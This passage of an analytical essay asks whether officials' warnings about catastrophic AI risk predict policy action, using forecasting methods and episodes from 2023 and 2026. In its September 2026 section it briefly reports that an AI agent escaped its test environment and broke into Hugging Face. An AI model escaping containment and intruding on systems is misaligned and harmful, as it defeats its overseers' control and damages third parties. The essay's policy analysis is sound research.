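If introducing a bill counts as policy action, every bill in the table qualifies. A stricter definition would count only measures that survive a change of government. Order 14110 doesn't meet it, because the order was revoked after less than 15 months. Britain's AI Safety Institute does, because Labour kept it after winning power in 2024. Although no statute created the institute, it counts as policy action because it has a budget.

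Counting bill introductions as policy action also makes the test partly circular. A member who introduces a bill against superintelligence normally explains the danger in a speech or press release, so the language and the action are almost the same event.

### What the language would have to add

Catastrophic-risk language is useful for prediction only if it improves on forecasts from information that is easier to get, such as the volume of news coverage, which party is in control and which bills are already pending. A common model for a yes-or-no outcome is *logistic regression*:

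log-odds of action = a + b × news coverage + c × party control + d × earlier bills + e × officials' warnings

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of action to the probability of no action. Every input must date from before the forecast period. The researcher fits the model with and without the last term on some countries or years, then compares the two versions' forecasts for others. This applies the idea of a Granger test to a rare event instead of a weekly count.

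The *Brier score* is one way to compare forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for action, 0 for none), so lower is better. Suppose the researcher forecasts 40 quarters from several countries, and governments acted in four of them. A forecast that gives every quarter a 10 percent chance of action scores 0.090. A second forecast gives a 25 percent chance to the eight quarters that followed heavy use of catastrophic-risk language and 6 percent to the other 32. If two of the four actions fell in each group, the second forecast scores 0.084, about 6 percent lower.

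That improvement is fragile. If one of the two actions that followed heavy language had been delayed into a quiet quarter, perhaps because a signature took longer than planned, the second forecast would have scored 0.094, and the researcher would have concluded that ignoring the language gives better forecasts.

The improvement in forecasts could also disappear once the model includes news coverage. If the eight quarters of heavy catastrophic-risk language were also the eight with the most coverage, a model that already used coverage could make the same forecasts without officials' statements. Researchers can separate the two only by using periods when officials were alarmed and the press was not, or the reverse.

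Adding more bills helps less than it seems to, because all 64 bills in the tracker faced the same amount of alarm in Congress in any given month and so provide only one observation of the language for that month. The model should probably also include the number of sitting days the legislature has left, because a legislature near the end of its session can't pass much, however worried its members are.

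### Speeches, attention and laws in general

Nobody appears to have run this test on catastrophic-risk language, but political scientists have studied executive speeches and legislative attention more broadly. Speeches predict laws best when they announce upcoming legislation. In the King's Speech, for example, the British government lists the bills it plans to put before Parliament, where it usually has a majority. American presidents have to ask Congress to pass the laws they want. Donna Hoffman and Alison Howard tracked these requests in State of the Union addresses over several decades and found that Congress enacted fewer than half.

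A warning without a request for action should predict policy action less well than a speech that includes one. Ursula von der Leyen's 2023 address contained both a warning about extinction and a request to finish the AI Act. If a study found that speeches like hers preceded laws, the request, rather than the warning, might explain the whole result. Coders can check this by separately recording whether each speech names a particular bill.

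Legislative attention does not translate evenly into law. Bryan Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared how much different stages of American politics change from year to year, and reported in 2003 that changes become more abrupt as decisions become harder to make. News coverage and hearings change fairly freely, while budgets mostly stay close to where they were and occasionally jump. They attribute this to friction, the effort of getting many people to agree. If AI follows the pattern, officials' alarm could surge several times with no legal effect and then precede a very large change. A study of a few years might cover only the surges that had no effect, or might include the one large change and exaggerate the link.

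### 2023: the letters, the order and the summit

The events of 2023 happened in the order one would expect if warnings lead to action. The pause letter appeared on 22 March and the extinction statement on 30 May. By the summer, there was so much coverage that *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, notes that the question of existential risk had by then reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Von der Leyen gave her speech in September. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the Bletchley summit opened two days later.

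The summit's declaration had no legal effect, so only the order counts as policy action here. The order was broader than the warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that it also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. ChatGPT had given the administration good reason to act on those subjects even if no one had mentioned extinction. The dates are therefore consistent with the warnings having influenced the parts about dangerous models, but also with the administration issuing the order anyway.

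### Spring 2026: a roundtable and an order on cybersecurity

In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. Of the eight members whose remarks Newsday reported, only Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, clearly raised the possibility of a catastrophe for humanity, asking whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that in ten years "the house is on fire" if Congress did nothing. Dave Min feared a revolution, apparently by constituents angry about AI's effects. Eric Burlison praised one company's automated manufacturing by comparing it to *Star Trek*.

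Many of the members were worried about Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had offered only to selected customers because it could break through cybersecurity defenses. On 2 June, President Trump signed Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models' cyber capabilities. By early August, a voluntary security review was operating, although its details were unclear, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

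The statements came from Congress, while the order came from the White House within about two months and concerned hacking, not the destruction Crane asked about. In a dataset that recorded only dates, this would still count as language followed by action. Mythos could easily have prompted both the statements and the order, so a forecasting test would have to include its release.

### September 2026: a warning that arrived after the bills

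Much of the legislation in the September episode predates the warning that made it famous. In July, OpenAI revealed that an AI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that she had to scroll a long way down her news to find reports of the break-in. If her experience was typical, this was a rare case in which officials had an incident to react to that the media had not covered heavily.

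Some lawmakers reacted. Kelley (2026) reported on 24 August, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add provisions on containing AI systems. Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced their ban on 3 September.

Five days later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, publicly agreed. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), more members of Congress reacted than after earlier warnings from AI companies' staff, including some who seldom take a strong position on AI. Solender reported that by 11 September dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

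The warning, the coverage and the official statements therefore all came within three days, so weekly data cannot separate them. Public statements also left out some doubters. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

Sources disagree about whether the warning produced a Senate bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), aides said the new bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee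 in the previous Congress. Work on the bill therefore can't have begun because of Coxon, though he may have made it more urgent or changed its contents.

Congress had little opportunity to pass anything, because the House had four working days left before the midterm elections when Congress returned on 14 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. Trump called the alarm a "hoax". Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged on 16 September that the chance to act before the elections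 was essentially gone.

The executive branch moved faster, but mostly by agreement with the industry. Trump met technology executives at the White House and on 29 September signed the order renaming AI, while companies signed their voluntary accord. Vice President JD Vance presented this as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Within a week, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

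By 4 December, Congress had enacted no law on catastrophic AI risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the stronger proposals it had. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast models gain capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Rep. Lori Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act.

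The revision of the FRONTIER Act suggests that counting bills misses part of the effect. The summer version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, while none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. But the revised act had lost its Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, at least for the time being. The September alarm may have pushed the proposals in this direction, but Democrats also won both chambers between September and December, and party control alone could explain the change.

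A count of statutes would also miss executive action. The Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the federal government gained considerable control over new models without a law. Whether the deadline counts as binding policy depends on what happens to a company that ignores it.

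### Two bills to ban superintelligence

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. Roll Call reports that the ban also covers "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons of mass destruction. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

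Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill went further than even some of its allies wanted. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with confronting the danger but called for "a more measured approach".

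In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had already introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get around the human authorities responsible for protecting it. Like the American bill, it would create criminal penalties, restrict precursors and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so the British and American bills may not be independent responses to the same danger.

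The British bill followed the 2023 summit, Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules and the Lords debates of January 2026. But Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government backing. Ahmed reports that by July a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. The appointment is probably a better sign of the government's priorities than the bill, although it doesn't show whether the minister will regulate AI or promote it.

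### Action without the language

A study that looks only at periods of alarm can't tell whether action is more common then. It also needs the quiet cases.

| | Policy action | No comparable action |
|---|---|---|
| Much catastrophic-risk language | US, 2023: Order 14110 | US Congress, September to December 2026: many bills but no law |
| Little or none | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | QUIET Act on AI robocalls, still at introduction in August 2026 |

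The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted law in Steptoe's tracker. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice. Supporters could argue for it without mentioning extinction.

Other cases are harder to place. Order 14409 belongs in the top row if Congress's language counts and in the bottom row if only the order's own words count. Britain since 2023 belongs in the left-hand column only if its institute counts as action. With so few cases, moving one or two could reverse the apparent relationship.

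The choice of cases introduces *selection bias*, a distortion that arises when the outcome affects which cases a researcher studies. Suppose that officials' alarm surged 100 times and action followed ten of those surges, no more often than it followed quiet periods. If people remember all ten of those surges but only five of the other 90, a researcher who works from remembered cases will find that action followed 10 of 15 surges, or two thirds. The best protection is to define a surge by a numerical rule, apply the rule to every month in several countries, and only then look up what happened next.

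Three American episodes are too few to establish a rate, even without selection bias. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals for the underlying rate, assuming the episodes are independent.

| Required outcome | Episodes with that outcome | Plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| A new presidential order on AI | 3 of 3 | 29 to 100% |
| Binding duties on developers | 1 of 3 | 1 to 91% |
| An act of Congress on catastrophic risk | 0 of 3 | 0 to 71% |

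The count in the first row includes an order that changed what agencies call AI. The count in the second would rise to two of three if the auditor deadline proved enforceable. The same companies, campaigners and legislators appear in several episodes, so the episodes are not really independent and the true uncertainty is even larger.

### Whether the language diverts policy from present harms

Some critics think that catastrophic-risk language makes policy worse, and one argument is that it serves the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which asked for more research whenever evidence of harm appeared. In his account, AI executives draw attention to future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control their creations. He notes that von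 der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules moments after reading the extinction statement, and that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

The sequence fits his theory, but companies had obvious commercial reasons to lobby against the act whether or not anyone feared extinction. The final act also placed duties on the makers of the most capable models, an odd result if the warnings were meant to protect those companies.

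The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. Among officials, catastrophic-risk language went with tougher proposals. Johnson and Trump, who dismissed the warnings, favoured self-regulation or opposed new rules, while Sanders, who repeated the warnings, wanted to send people to prison. But the alarm first led to a meeting with executives and a voluntary accord, which is roughly what Kayser-Bril would have predicted.

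The other version of the argument, made in a Noema essay, is that talk of extinction could distract regulators from problems such as surveillance and disinformation. Some officials agree. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

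Swoboda and colleagues break the displacement argument into premises and find little support for them. If talk of existential risk had captured legislators, they argue, California's governor should have favoured bills on future dangers, but Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. They also think ChatGPT explains the surge of investment in AI better than fear of extinction does. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since a regulator worried about bias might put effort into cleaning training data, which would do little to prevent a loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

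Part of their evidence is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics and related harms, measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady while attention to existential risk rose, and that organisations working on those harms continued to receive funding. This is evidence against a collapse of interest in present harms, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Interest in AI in general was growing after ChatGPT, and present harms might have received even more attention without competition from existential risk. Grants can also take a long time to reflect a change in interest, and Grunewald was writing only months after the two open letters.

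The bills in Congress support the same conclusion. About 59 of the 64 in the two sections of Steptoe's tracker concern matters other than large-scale danger, including fraud, deepfakes and chatbots for children. So do all three that had passed at least one chamber. The House passed a package on children's online safety on 29 June 2026, two months after Crane asked about humanity's destruction. Congress was still able to work on present harms, though it might have done more.

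Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested displacement experimentally. In three online studies in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or five on one theme: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. They assigned participants to groups at random, so prior opinions or other news can't explain differences between the groups.

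Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

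One result gave the critics some support. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range expected by chance. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, so a small reduction in these ratings remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

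The experiments are good evidence about public opinion shortly after people read a few headlines. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures. People can worry about deepfakes and extinction at once, but committees have to divide limited time between them. Researchers could check whether bills on present harms wait longer for a hearing after catastrophic-risk language surges, using other technology bills for comparison. September 2026 would be a poor first case, because the House had so few days left that most AI bills would have waited anyway.
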